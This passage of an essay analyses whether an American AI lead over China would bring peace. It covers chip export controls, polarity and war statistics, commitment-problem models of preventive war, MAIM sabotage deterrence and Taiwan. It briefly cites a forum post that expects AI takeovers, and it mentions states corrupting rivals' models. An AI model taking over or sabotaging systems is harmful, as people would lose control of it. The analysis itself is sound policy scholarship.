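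The strongest evidence comes from 2025, when China began to turn down chips that the United States was willing to sell. The United States banned the H20, a weakened Nvidia chip designed for China, in April and allowed it again in July. Chinese officials then summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws and urged companies not to buy the chip. In September, according to the Financial Times, they told the largest technology companies to stop ordering another of Nvidia's chips for the Chinese market. In October Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. In November Reuters reported that data centres with state funding could no longer use foreign AI chips.

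A government that only wanted the best AI as soon as possible would have taken whatever chips it could get. Refusing them slows Chinese companies down now in return for less dependence later, and states that fear a dominant power often accept this kind of trade. DeepSeek's experience suggests that the slowdown is real. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the company had tried to train its next model on Huawei chips, as officials had encouraged, but went back to Nvidia's after repeated failures.

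Protectionism could explain some of this too, since Chinese chipmakers gain from a closed market whatever Beijing thinks of American power. China may also have refused the chips to bargain for better ones. In December 2025 Donald Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is much more powerful than the H20. Chinese customs officers blocked it at first, but in January 2026 the government approved some purchases by large technology companies, according to Reuters. Beijing seems to have been willing to depend on the United States a little longer for a chip that was good enough.

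A state may also try to balance against a dominant power without succeeding. The hardest part of chipmaking to copy is extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses light of a very short wavelength to print the smallest features on a chip. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that do this, and the Dutch government has never allowed it to ship one to China. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, used older machines to make a fairly advanced processor for a 2023 Huawei phone, but this method takes more steps and wastes more chips. According to the forecast Anthropic cited, Huawei's output of computing power will fall even further behind Nvidia's in 2027.

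In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet machine with the help of former ASML engineers. The prototype could produce extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The Chinese government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Both dates fall near the end of the period Amodei considered critical.

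## Which kind of system has had fewer and smaller wars?

If China cannot build its own advanced chips, the American lead in AI may last for a long time. Whether such a world would also be peaceful is a separate question. Political scientists have listed the wars between states since 1816 and between great powers since 1495, and we can use these lists to compare periods with one, two and several great powers.

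### Wars and deaths since 1816

Most of the figures come from two projects. Correlates of War, which also compiles the CINC index, records wars between states since 1816 in which at least 1,000 people died in battle. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which starts in 1946, records a conflict when fighting that involves a government kills at least 25 people in a year, and classes it as a war when the year's battle deaths reach 1,000.

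The multipolar period, from 1816 to 1945, had the most wars between great powers. There were at least seven: the Crimean War, the wars of 1859, 1866 and 1870 that created modern Italy and Germany, the Russo-Japanese War, and the two world wars. The Cold War had none, or one if China counts as a great power in Korea, and there have been none since. The multipolar period also had by far the most deaths. By the Correlates of War count, about 8.6 million soldiers died in the First World War and 16.6 million in the Second. The two deadliest wars since then were Vietnam, with about 2.1 million battle deaths, and Korea, with about 1.25 million, according to Bethany Lacina and Nils Petter Gleditsch's *Monitoring Trends in Global Combat* (2005).

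But two wars account for most of that gap in deaths. Europe's great powers, of which there were at least five, also went from 1871 to 1914 without fighting each other, about as long as the Cold War lasted. Levy (2017), in *War and Peace*, writes that great-power wars averaged one a decade over five centuries but became less frequent over time. That decline began while Europe still had many great powers, so part of the quiet since 1945 may continue an older trend.

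Battle deaths were lower after the Cold War than during it, at least relative to population. The Korean War killed about 400,000 people a year in battle when the world had some 2.5 billion people, or about 16 for every 100,000. In 2025, one of the worst years since 1989, all conflicts involving a state caused about 153,000 battle deaths (Rustad 2026, *Conflict Trends*), or fewer than 2 for every 100,000.

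The number of conflicts, however, is rising. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) lists eight conflicts between states in 2025, up from two in 2023 and the most in any year since 1946. Including civil conflicts, there were 65, also a record, and 13 of them were wars, the most since 1992. Some of the eight were short, such as the four days of fighting between India and Pakistan in May. The war between Russia and Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people during the year, about 62 per cent of all battle deaths. Another 76,500 people died in attacks on civilians, mostly because of massacres in Sudan, which have no obvious connection with the number of great powers.

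The yearly totals also vary widely. *The Peace That Never Came*, a personal web page that compiles the Uppsala data, gives about 53,000 battle deaths for 2019, 277,000 for 2022 (when the wars in Ethiopia and Ukraine overlapped), and 128,000 for 2024. The number of great powers did not change that quickly, so most of the variation must have other causes.

### How a lone power gets into wars

Wohlforth's argument that a unipolar world is peaceful was about the major powers, and Monteiro asked what happens to the other states. Monteiro defines major powers as states that can deter the leading power, which in practice means those with nuclear weapons, and calls the rest minor powers. In a world with two or more great powers, a threatened minor power can look for a sponsor, and its quarrel may then grow into a confrontation between great powers. When there is only one great power, a minor power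 that falls out with it has no other great power to turn to for help.

Most minor powers therefore go along with the leader. A few refuse, often because the leader protects a neighbour they have a grievance against. These states try to arm themselves, and the best protection they can get is a nuclear weapon. The leader wants to prevent that, because a nuclear-armed state is harder to threaten. They cannot convincingly promise to stay disarmed, and the leader cannot convincingly promise to leave them alone if they do, so it may decide to attack before they get one.

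Iraq experienced both parts of this. In 1990 Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait, expecting the United States to accept it, and the Soviet Union was too weak to protect him. After the defeat his foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, lamented, "We don't have a patron anymore." In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq largely to end weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. Monteiro notes that two weeks after Baghdad fell, North Korean officials told the Americans that North Korea had nuclear weapons.

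Two other cases fit the argument fairly well. Libya agreed to give up its nuclear programme in December 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. In June 2025 American bombers struck Iran's nuclear sites, the kind of preventive attack Monteiro expected. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, counts confrontations involving the United States, Iran, Israel and Yemen among that year's interstate conflicts. The web page with the Uppsala totals also reports a wider war among Iran, Israel and the United States from February 2026.

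A leader could avoid these wars by withdrawing from other regions, but Monteiro expects the states there to fight each other more once nobody manages their disputes. He concludes that none of the leader's options brings peace everywhere. The United States has never withdrawn globally, so he has no case on which to test his prediction about withdrawal. His closest example is the Kargil war between India and Pakistan, which broke out in 1999 while American forces were busy in Kosovo, but he mentions that Pakistan had begun planning the operation years earlier.

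Monteiro then used the Correlates of War list to compare the three kinds of system. He counted only the United States and the Soviet Union as great powers from 1946 to 1989, and only the United States from 1990 to 2011.

| | Multipolar, 1816–1945 | Bipolar, 1946–1989 | Unipolar, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
| Of which at war | 143 (18%) | 14 (16%) | 13 (59%) |
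| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Wars per great-power year | 4.2% | 3.4% | 18.2% |

A great-power year is one great power existing for one year, so two superpowers had 88 of them in 44 years. By this count, the unipolar period looks by far the worst. It would look even worse if the count continued to 2021, when American troops left Afghanistan, because the United States would then have been at war in 23 of 32 years.

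The 59 per cent figure depends heavily on Afghanistan and Iraq. The thirteen years of war are 1991, 1999 and 2001 to 2011, and in most of them American troops were fighting insurgents, not another state. If only the invasions count in those two wars, both of which toppled the government within months, four of the 22 years remain, or 18 per cent, the same as under multipolarity. If the insurgencies count, the Soviet war in Afghanistan should count too, although Correlates of War does not class it as a war between states. It was fought in eleven calendar years, and adding them would raise the bipolar figure from 16 to about 28 per cent.

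The bottom row is also misleading. Monteiro describes it as the probability that a war involving a great power would begin in a given year, but he divides the number of wars by great-power years, and the multipolar world had about six great powers at a time. Per calendar year, a war involving a great power began about every four years under multipolarity, every fifteen under bipolarity and every five or six under unipolarity. The bipolar period still has the lowest rate, and the unipolar period moves from last place to second.

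Wohlforth (2012), in *Review of Unrest Assured*, dismissed the measure as "a very convoluted way to say" Iraq and Afghanistan. He argued that the unipolar period was the most peaceful since the modern system of states took shape in the seventeenth century, whether measured by the number of wars, the number of people killed or an individual's chance of dying in organised violence. He also asked how a theory about relations between states could explain long fights with insurgents, which had caused well over 90 per cent of the casualties and costs of American wars since 1990. The figures available in 2012 supported his comparison. But his measures cover the whole world and can improve while the leading power fights more often, so both men could be right about their own part of the evidence.

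Michael Beckley, a political scientist then at Tufts University, disputed the mechanism in Wohlforth, Beckley and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 3* (2015), a symposium on Monteiro's book. He noted that no country had started a new nuclear weapons programme since 1991. Every state on Monteiro's list of troublemakers had begun its programme during the Cold War, when sponsors were supposedly available. Syria may be an exception, since it was building a reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007. Beckley also thought a lone power had less reason to fight over small countries. During the Cold War any of them might tip the balance, so both superpowers intervened constantly, whereas a unipole can ignore most of them. However, the American record after 2001 suggests that a unipole may still invade small countries it could ignore.

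In that book, *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014), Monteiro argued that a leader can keep its position if it defends the military status quo and lets other major powers grow richer. A nuclear-armed state with good economic prospects is already safe, so it has little reason to pay for a worldwide military rivalry. Controls on AI chips instead hold a rival back in the technology it most wants. If Monteiro is right, the policy that Amodei recommends for reaching a unipolar AI world would push China towards the rivalry that ends unipolarity.

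Beckley doubted that accommodation would work on China. Its leaders want control of Taiwan and fewer American alliances along their coast, and they had raised the defence budget by 170 per cent in a decade. He added that if nuclear weapons do rule out a major war, they may make a small conventional one look safer. Monteiro expected that even if the United States followed his advice, it would frequently go to war, though against weaker states.

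### Nuclear weapons, trade and democracy

The lack of great-power war since 1945 is the best evidence that something changed. The great powers fought seven wars with each other in the 130 years from 1816 to 1945. At that rate, there would have been about a 9 per cent chance of no such war in the 44 years of the Cold War, so luck could explain that period. For the 80 years from 1946 to 2025, the chance falls to between 1 and 2 per cent, which is harder to put down to luck. (This calculation treats the wars as independent and leaves out China's part in the Korean War.) But those 80 years include both a bipolar and a unipolar period, so a change in the number of great powers cannot easily explain the lack of war throughout.

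Nuclear weapons existed throughout the bipolar and unipolar periods. The Stimson Center calls them a "giant confounding variable" for any claim about polarity and stability, and notes that there has not yet been a fully multipolar world with nuclear weapons. Monteiro's theory also depends on them. He expects peace between the leader and the major powers because the major powers can deter the leader. If the leader could disarm a nuclear rival, that rival would become a minor power, the kind of state he expects the leader to fight. He thought the leader was unlikely to gain this ability, and wrote that being able to disarm everyone might end anarchy altogether, which would put the result outside his theory.

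Trade explains less. The United States and the Soviet Union traded very little and stayed at peace, while Britain and Germany were among each other's best customers in 1913, the year before they went to war. However, in *Triangulating Peace* (2001), the political scientists Bruce Russett and John Oneal compared pairs of states from the late nineteenth century to the early 1990s and found that those that traded more had fewer military disputes. Trade could therefore help to explain the calm between the United States and China after 1990.

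Russett and Oneal also found fewer disputes between democracies. Shared democracy cannot account for peace between Washington and either Moscow or Beijing, but it probably matters for the rest of Wohlforth's evidence. Japan, Germany, Britain and France were the richest states after the United States in the 1990s, and all were democracies allied with it. Polarity, alliance and democracy all predict that they would not arm against each other, so these countries alone don't show which of the three kept them from doing so.

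### What the statistical studies found

J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey ran the first well-known statistical test in *Capability Distribution, Uncertainty, and Major Power War, 1820–1965* (1972). They started from a premise both sides in the argument accepted, that the winner of a war is easy to predict when one power is far ahead and hard to predict when the powers are about equal. Believers in the balance of power thought this uncertainty made governments careful, while believers in preponderance thought it tempted them to gamble.

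To measure how unequal the great powers were, they used the index that Wohlforth later borrowed. Lee Ray and Bentley (2010), in *Power Concentration and Interstate Conflict*, call it CON. For *n* major powers with shares *s*, it is

√[(Σ*s*² − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)]

Squaring the shares gives extra weight to the largest ones, and the 1/*n* terms keep the score between 0 and 1 no matter how many powers there are.

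Suppose there are five major powers and two of them hold 50 per cent each. The squares of the shares add up to 0.50, and the index is √(0.30/0.80), or 0.61. If one power holds 60 per cent and the other four hold 10 per cent each, the squares add up to 0.40 and the index is √(0.20/0.80), or 0.50. The bipolar world scores higher, as with the Cold War peak in Wohlforth's data, so a researcher who reads a high score as unipolarity will take the bipolar world for the more unipolar of the two.

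The index also depends on which states are on the list. If the three powerless states in the first example are removed, *n* becomes 2 and the index for the remaining pair is 0, although nothing in the world has changed. So anyone calculating the index for 1960 must first decide whether Britain, France and China were major powers that year.

Singer and his co-authors divided the years from 1820 to 1965 into five-year periods and tested whether the concentration of power, and changes in it, predicted how much war the major powers fought. They found hardly any relationship over the whole period. Higher concentration went with more war in the nineteenth century, as believers in the balance of power expected, but with less war in the twentieth. Each century had only about fifteen observations, and the two world wars dominate the twentieth-century data.

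Mansfield (1992), in *The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War*, offered a way to reconcile these results. He found that wars were most frequent at middle levels of concentration and rarer at both ends. One explanation is that when powers are nearly equal, many coalitions can stop an aggressor, and when one is far ahead, resistance is pointless. In between, a strong state can hope to win because few coalitions could block it. This is another reason to worry about the period between a modest lead and an overwhelming one. But the concentration index reached some of its highest values just after the two world wars, when most of the powers were too exhausted to begin another, so the rarity of wars at high concentration may be a result of the previous war.

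A high score can also have more than one cause. Mansfield split the index into the number of major powers and the inequality among them. If *V* is the standard deviation of the shares divided by their average, the formula above simplifies to *V*/√(*n* − 1). Mansfield argued in *Concentration, Polarity, and the Distribution of Power* (1993) that scholars who rely on polarity to describe the distribution of power should pay more attention to concentration. The five-power examples support him, since neither measure can be worked out from the other.

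In a 1985 essay on polarity and stability, Levy sorted the years from 1495 to 1975 into unipolar, bipolar and multipolar periods. Wars between great powers were less severe in the bipolar periods than in the multipolar ones, and the unipolar periods were the worst. This is not strong evidence against Amodei's preferred world, because Levy's classification is disputed. His unipolar periods include the years when Louis XIV and Napoleon were fighting much of Europe. Monteiro treats France under both rulers as part of a bipolar or unbalanced multipolar system, because other states could match it in at least some kinds of power. He counts no system before 1990 as unipolar.

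Ted Hopf's *Polarity, the Offense-Defense Balance, and War* (1991) compares Europe before and after one change in polarity. Europe had several great powers from 1495, but by 1521 Charles V had combined Spain and its possessions with the Habsburg lands, and Hopf treats the years from then until 1559 as bipolar. The amount of war was nearly the same in both periods. Hopf thought the balance between attack and defence, meaning how easy it was to conquer territory compared with holding it, explained the level of war better than the number of great powers did. The comparison is a useful test because the region and most of the rivals stayed the same and nobody had nuclear weapons. But it covers only one change in one region, and historians could reasonably argue that France still counted as a third great power.

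Polarity can also describe how states are allied rather than how strong they are. In 1914 Europe had at least five strong powers, but most of them belonged to one of two alliances. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, in *Systemic Polarization and the Occurrence and Duration of War* (1978), grouped states by how similar their alliance commitments were and counted each group as a pole. Between 1816 and 1965 the number of poles did not predict war. In the twentieth century, though not in the nineteenth, wars tended to follow periods when ties within the groups had been tightening.

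Wayman's *Bipolarity and War* separates the two meanings using data on the major powers from 1816 to 1965. Wars were smaller when power was concentrated in two states, but war was more likely to break out when alliances formed two clusters. A researcher who mixes the two kinds of bipolarity may therefore find that their effects cancel out. This matters for Amodei's plan because a coalition of democracies that shuts out China could produce two alliance blocs, the more dangerous kind of bipolarity by Wayman's results, even if the United States were far ahead in AI.

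In *The Behavioral Origins of War* (2004), D. Scott Bennett and Allan Stam tested variables from a wide range of theories in the same model, using data on pairs of states for each year from 1816 to 1992. The variables included the balance of forces between the two states, their types of government and the structure of the international system. No theory did well enough to displace the others, and Bennett and Stam concluded that war has many partial causes that researchers have to consider together.

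Studies of this kind can have hundreds of thousands of observations, which makes them look far more informative about polarity than they are. Every pair of states in 1975 was in the same bipolar system. Adding more pairs improves estimates of the effects of shared borders and trade, which vary between pairs, but adds almost no information about the effect of bipolarity.

### One case of each

Since 1816 there has been one global bipolar system and one unipolar system, and both began after the United States had nuclear weapons. Any difference in how much war they had could come from the number of great powers or from anything else that changed around 1990.

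As the Soviet Union broke up, wars began in Tajikistan, Chechnya and Nagorno-Karabakh. The end of superpower rivalry also cut off money and weapons that had kept other wars going, and governments and rebels made peace in El Salvador and Mozambique in 1992. The collapse of one superpower caused both the new wars and the peace settlements. A world that had been unipolar for fifty years would not have the same burst of new states or the same proxy wars to wind down. The fifteen years after 1990 are therefore a poor guide to how much violence a settled unipolar system would have.

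Scholars disagree about which periods belong to which system. The Stimson Center cites three analyses that classify 1919 differently, as unipolar, balanced multipolar and unbalanced multipolar. It also quotes the political scientist Joseph Grieco, who saw very few empirical or logical grounds for thinking that polarity affects the incidence of war. That is probably too strong, since Waltz and Wohlforth both describe plausible ways polarity could affect it. But with so few cases, a moderate effect would be almost impossible to detect.

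More years of data will not help much while scholars disagree about whether the world is still unipolar. If Brooks and Wohlforth are right that the United States is still the only superpower, the war in Ukraine and the record number of conflicts in 2025 belong to the unipolar period, and Wohlforth's claim that this period was the most peaceful ever needs at least some qualification. If Lind is right that China is already a second pole, those conflicts belong to a new bipolar period, which has so far had more wars between states than the last years of the unipolar period.

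## What happens while a lead is being won or lost?

Studies of war and polarity compare periods with one, two or several great powers, as Amodei does with his unipolar and bipolar worlds. But to reach the unipolar world he prefers, the United States would have to turn a narrow lead into a commanding one while China watched. That transition could be more dangerous than either world would be once established.

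### Why a rising state's promises are worth little

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments should usually be able to find a settlement that each prefers to fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail to. One reason is that they disagree about who would win. Another is the commitment problem. If a state is growing stronger, it will soon be able to demand better terms, and nobody can make it keep a promise to accept today's. Its rival may then prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

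Germany's generals reasoned this way before the First World War. Russia was enlarging its army and building railways towards the German border, and they expected it to finish by 1917. The foreign minister later said that Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, had urged him in the spring of 1914 to bring about a war soon. Russia could have promised to leave Germany alone, but by 1917 it would have been strong enough to break the promise.

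In 2006 another political scientist, Robert Powell, showed that the shift in power has to be both large and fast to cause a war in this way. In a simplified version of his argument, two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period, and a war would settle its ownership for good. The declining state would win with probability *p*₁ if it fought now and *p*₂ if it fought later. War lowers its payoff by *d* per period, and it weights the future by δ, a number between 0 and 1.

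If the declining state fights now, it can expect *p*₁ − *d* per period on average. If it waits, the most the rising state can offer is the whole prize for one period, which counts for 1 − δ of the total. After that, the rising state only has to match what its rival could get by fighting late. That is *p*₂ − *d*, or nothing if a late war would cost more than it could win. So the declining state fights if

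*p*₁ − *d* > (1 − δ) + δ · max(0, *p*₂ − *d*)

With δ = 0.9 and an even chance of winning now (*p*₁ = 0.5), the results are:

| Chance of winning later | Cost of war | Value of fighting now | Most it can get by waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | war |
| 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.415 | peace |
| 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.10 | peace |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.10 | peace |

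When war does little damage, a sudden fall in the declining state's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.1 causes a war, but a slip to 0.45 does not. The pace of the decline matters as much as its size. If the chance fell from 0.5 to 0.1 in eight steps of 0.05, the rising state could keep the peace at every step by making concessions, though these would have to be large. In the first period, the declining state would accept no less than 85 per cent of the prize.

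The two rows with a high cost of war show the effect of nuclear weapons. At 0.45, war is so destructive that the declining state prefers to wait, even though it will soon have nothing. But the table gives a state at its rival's mercy a payoff of zero. Suppose its leaders instead rate that position at −0.2 per period, whether they reach it by losing a war or by waiting. If their chance of winning is about to fall from 0.5 to 0.1, fighting now is worth 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.45 = −0.05 and waiting is worth 0.1 − 0.18 = −0.08, so they fight. Nuclear weapons therefore do less to prevent war when a government expects its rival to destroy it.

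### Sabotage in place of war

Most writers who apply this argument to AI have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at nearly all mental work, or superintelligence, which would far surpass them. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed using the fear of a rival's breakthrough to keep the peace. If any state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, and because every state would expect this, none would try. The three men called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and thought it already described relations between the AI powers.

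*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats such a regime as a possible default and describes how the sabotage might escalate. A state could start by launching cyberattacks or corrupting a rival's models, then destroy data centres or chip supply chains. Threats alone might be enough if they led other countries to police themselves. The paper acknowledges uncertainty about how likely or stable the regime would be.

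Sabotage appeals to a state that fears decline because it costs far less than war, but it may only delay a rival. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, which American and Israeli agencies reportedly built, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Iran replaced them, and within a few years it had many more than before.

MAIM also depends on how well states can see what their rivals are doing. In the illustration above, power shifts by itself, but a government chooses whether to build more powerful AI. Monteiro and Alexandre Debs studied this difference in a 2014 article. If a rival can see the investment and would attack because of it, the state has no reason to invest, and there is no war. The danger comes when the rival can't see clearly whether the state is investing. The state may then invest and hope that nobody notices, or the rival may attack a programme that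 does not exist, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003.

A researcher at RAND, an American policy research organisation, doubts that the United States and China could see each other's AI progress well enough to know when to attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he points out that AI models improve a little at a time, with no clear signal like an atomic programme's first test. He also thinks the threat is not credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. MAIM's supporters can answer that hackers might only need to ruin the one training run that matters. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows whether hackers could do that reliably.

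Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises a different problem. If developers learned to protect their projects against hackers and other covert sabotage, a rival could threaten them only with missiles, and they think that would be dangerously unstable. They do see an advantage in MAIM over a race, because mutual deterrence slows both sides down. But each side has good reasons to improve its security anyway, if only to stop the other from stealing its models. As one side's security improves, its rival has fewer options between doing nothing and bombing a data centre.

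MAIM is more convincing as a prediction that AI powers will spy on and hack each other than as a way to keep the peace. Deterrence needs a clear line and a threat of punishment that the other side believes, and so far MAIM has neither.

### Would a rival notice, and would it believe?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind the case for an American race to superintelligence are reasons not to race. Supporters of a race usually assume that superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If both are true, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival and would have reason to attack it before it was finished. They might use hackers, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, if they thought they could keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman cite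 Amodei's "eternal 1991" as the kind of statement that gives both governments reason to worry.

They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war, and they find a problem with each:

- China and Russia might not understand what superintelligence would mean. But then they would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to.
- The United States might keep its progress secret. But a huge project uses a lot of power and many chips, and foreign agents can watch what its researchers do.
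- China might think it could still win, and so hold back. But that takes a close race, which would leave the United States no time to spare for safety.

The United States gets no lasting lead if Chinese spies can steal its research, but China has a stronger reason to attack if they cannot. Very strict security would also tend to concentrate the work in a few places, where a single strike would do more damage.

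The last of the three ways is close to the present situation. Amodei now puts the American lead at six to twelve months, and China's refusal of some American chips in 2025 suggests that its leaders thought they had time to build their own. A lead of several years might remove that confidence, so in Katzke and Futerman's terms Amodei would be giving up the most realistic of the three conditions for peace. They say, however, that the United States can pursue a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence, so export controls alone need not provoke an attack.

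They also mention a war game in which the countries that fell behind regularly went to war with the leader. This is weak evidence, because players face no real consequences for starting a nuclear crisis. Real governments have usually been more careful with nuclear-armed rivals.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give several reasons to doubt that a state would attack a rival's AI programme. Superintelligence does not exist yet, and politicians with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop the programme. Bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless, and Rendall and his co-authors find it hard to imagine either the United States or China doing that. They don't rule out a strike, because the United States risked nuclear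 war in the Cuban missile crisis over weapons that they think threatened to give its rival a decisive advantage. They think a strike would be most likely if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very fast.

Governments might not recognise that moment when it came. In IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney argues that China has capable spies and that American AI companies are not secure enough to keep them out. If so, Beijing's beliefs about American AI should be roughly accurate. IAPS also gives the counterargument that influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's kind of language model will ever lead to superintelligence. If the doubters are wrong, China might spend the critical years on other kinds of AI and realise its mistake too late.

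Disbelief would make a preventive attack less likely, but it wouldn't make the shift in power any smaller. China could recognize the shift later, during a crisis, when it had fewer choices. It might also overestimate an American system and attack over a threat that was not real. Rendall and his colleagues note that AI systems are much harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so each side could expect to win a war. This is Fearon's other cause of war, and it can lead to war without a shift in power.

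Even a government that knows about a rival's secret programme and believes the evidence may be slow to act. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a Soviet scientist, defected to Britain and revealed a huge and illegal biological weapons programme. American and British inspectors did not visit its sites until January 1991. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a forum post, uses this case to suggest that if a country were caught building superintelligence, it might keep other states quiet for a few months with minor concessions. A few months might be enough if the AI were improving quickly. The post still predicts that discovery would lead to threats, sabotage or a pre-emptive attack. Its author guesses that an attempt at a unipolar outcome has a one in four chance of avoiding catastrophe, though most of the catastrophes he has in mind are AI takeovers rather than wars.

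Amodei's public claim that AI has begun to speed up its own development makes disbelief a little harder. But the Global Times editorial about his September 2026 essay did not treat the claim as an emergency. People who don't believe him may react that way, but so may people who believe him and would rather not show it.

### The leader's own temptation

Most of these writers worry about an attack by the state that is behind. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, compared three scenarios for preventive war. They concluded that war was unlikely in absolute terms, but thought a state was more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop another state from getting one. RAND's later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

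The illustration shows one way this can happen. Suppose the cost of war is again high, at 0.45, and the chance of winning again falls by 0.4, but from 0.9 instead of 0.5, as it might for a state whose monopoly is about to be broken by a rival. Fighting now is worth 0.45, and waiting is worth at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145, so the leader fights. A state that started from an even chance stayed at peace after the same fall because it had worse odds and less to lose from sharing the prize. Power transition theorists expect the most danger when a challenger has nearly caught up, but here the leader fights while it is still far ahead.

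The example makes a strong assumption, that a lead in AI gives a 90 per cent chance of victory over a nuclear-armed rival. During the American monopoly on the atomic bomb, some officials talked about preventive war, but no president ordered one. Fearon himself is sceptical that AI could overcome nuclear deterrence. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to disarm a nuclear state.

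Still, this result applies to Amodei's preferred world, because the United States would be the declining state once China began to catch up. Amodei expects the critical period to be over by 2030, but if it lasts longer, Washington could face a temptation that he doesn't discuss. A government that feared being overtaken would also be reluctant to use part of its lead for safety work, as he wants, because that would let its rival come closer.

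Burdette and Demelash's framework has four parts: how large and fast the expected shift is, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether conflict with the rival looks inevitable anyway. The first three correspond roughly to the probabilities and the cost in the illustration, and the fourth resembles the assumption that a stronger rival would treat the loser badly. In a later version of the working paper, quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, they write that pressure to attack is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and also think that changes will be fast and that the first state to get there will stay ahead. Leaders who thought they could avoid a general war might then "roll the iron dice" and attack.

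Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw that advisers who explain to leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more likely to attack a rival, and that keeping leaders uninformed is hardly better. Amodei's essays could also make an attack more likely. His comparison with medieval swordsmen is aimed at the US government, but Chinese leaders can read it too and be persuaded by the same argument.

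Clark's summary also gives a reason for calm. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, as Ding expects, a country that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to gamble. This is the case of the eight small steps, where the total loss is the same but peace holds.

### Taiwan

If either government did decide to use force, Taiwan would be a more likely target than the American mainland, which would be very dangerous for China to attack. Rendall and colleagues point out that Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and that China and the United States already dispute its status. They think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. They discuss this only briefly, but there are further reasons to take it seriously.

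China could slow American AI without striking the United States, by blockading Taiwan or wrecking its chip factories. Chinese leaders might therefore expect a less damaging war than if they attacked the United States directly. China also claims Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AI, so it wouldn't need to persuade its public or other states that a data centre was a threat. An attack could both slow American AI and advance that claim, and American leaders would struggle to tell how much each aim mattered.

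Export controls may have weakened one of China's reasons not to attack Taiwan. Some writers have called Taiwan's chip industry a "silicon shield", because a war would cut China off from chips that it needs. In November 2024, on American orders, the Taiwanese company TSMC stopped supplying Chinese customers with many of the advanced chips that AI developers use. China still buys large numbers of other chips from Taiwan, so it still has this reason to avoid a war. But China now has less to lose in AI from a war than it did, and the United States has more.

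However, an attack on Taiwan would come too late to stop a breakthrough that was already under way. American companies would keep the chips they had installed, and a model that was improving itself would run on those. Destroying the factories would mainly reduce the supply of chips in later years. So a government that wanted to stop a breakthrough by attacking Taiwan would have to act early, when it was least sure that the danger was real. That is a good reason to expect China not to attack Taiwan over AI alone. But in a crisis that started for other reasons, fear of falling behind could make leaders in Beijing less willing to back down.

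TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona, which should gradually reduce the damage an attack on Taiwan could do to American AI. It might also make Washington less willing to defend the island, so Taiwan's government has an interest in keeping the most advanced production at home.

### What export controls do to these fears

Export controls can slow China's rise, which makes the United States less likely to panic about losing its lead. But they also make China fall behind faster, which could push it toward war, as the American oil embargo did Japan in 1941. Japan's planners could calculate roughly when their navy would run out of fuel, and they chose to fight before then. A chip shortage, unlike an oil shortage, does not stop a country's ships and aircraft, and China has a growing chip industry of its own. It also has nuclear weapons, which give it less to fear than Japan had. A chip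 embargo is therefore much less likely to cause a war, but it raises the same fear of growing weaker by waiting.

By this reasoning, the timing of the controls matters. If a modest gap widens slowly, like the small steps in the illustration, China has years to adjust. Amodei wants the controls to have their greatest effect when AI is improving fastest, because a short lead might then become a lasting one. The RAND paper identified that combination of speed and permanence as the most dangerous.

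Amodei's offer to share the benefits of AI faces the commitment problem, because it mostly concerns the period when the United States would be strongest. In the illustration, only payments made during the shift, or measures that keep the shift small, can prevent a war. Selling China some good chips does both. Rendall and colleagues cite the repeated loosening of the controls, including allowing sales of Nvidia's H200, as a sign that Washington has not consistently been racing. They add that China does not obviously seem to be racing either, at least in public, though it could be forced to race if Americans keep saying that a race is on.

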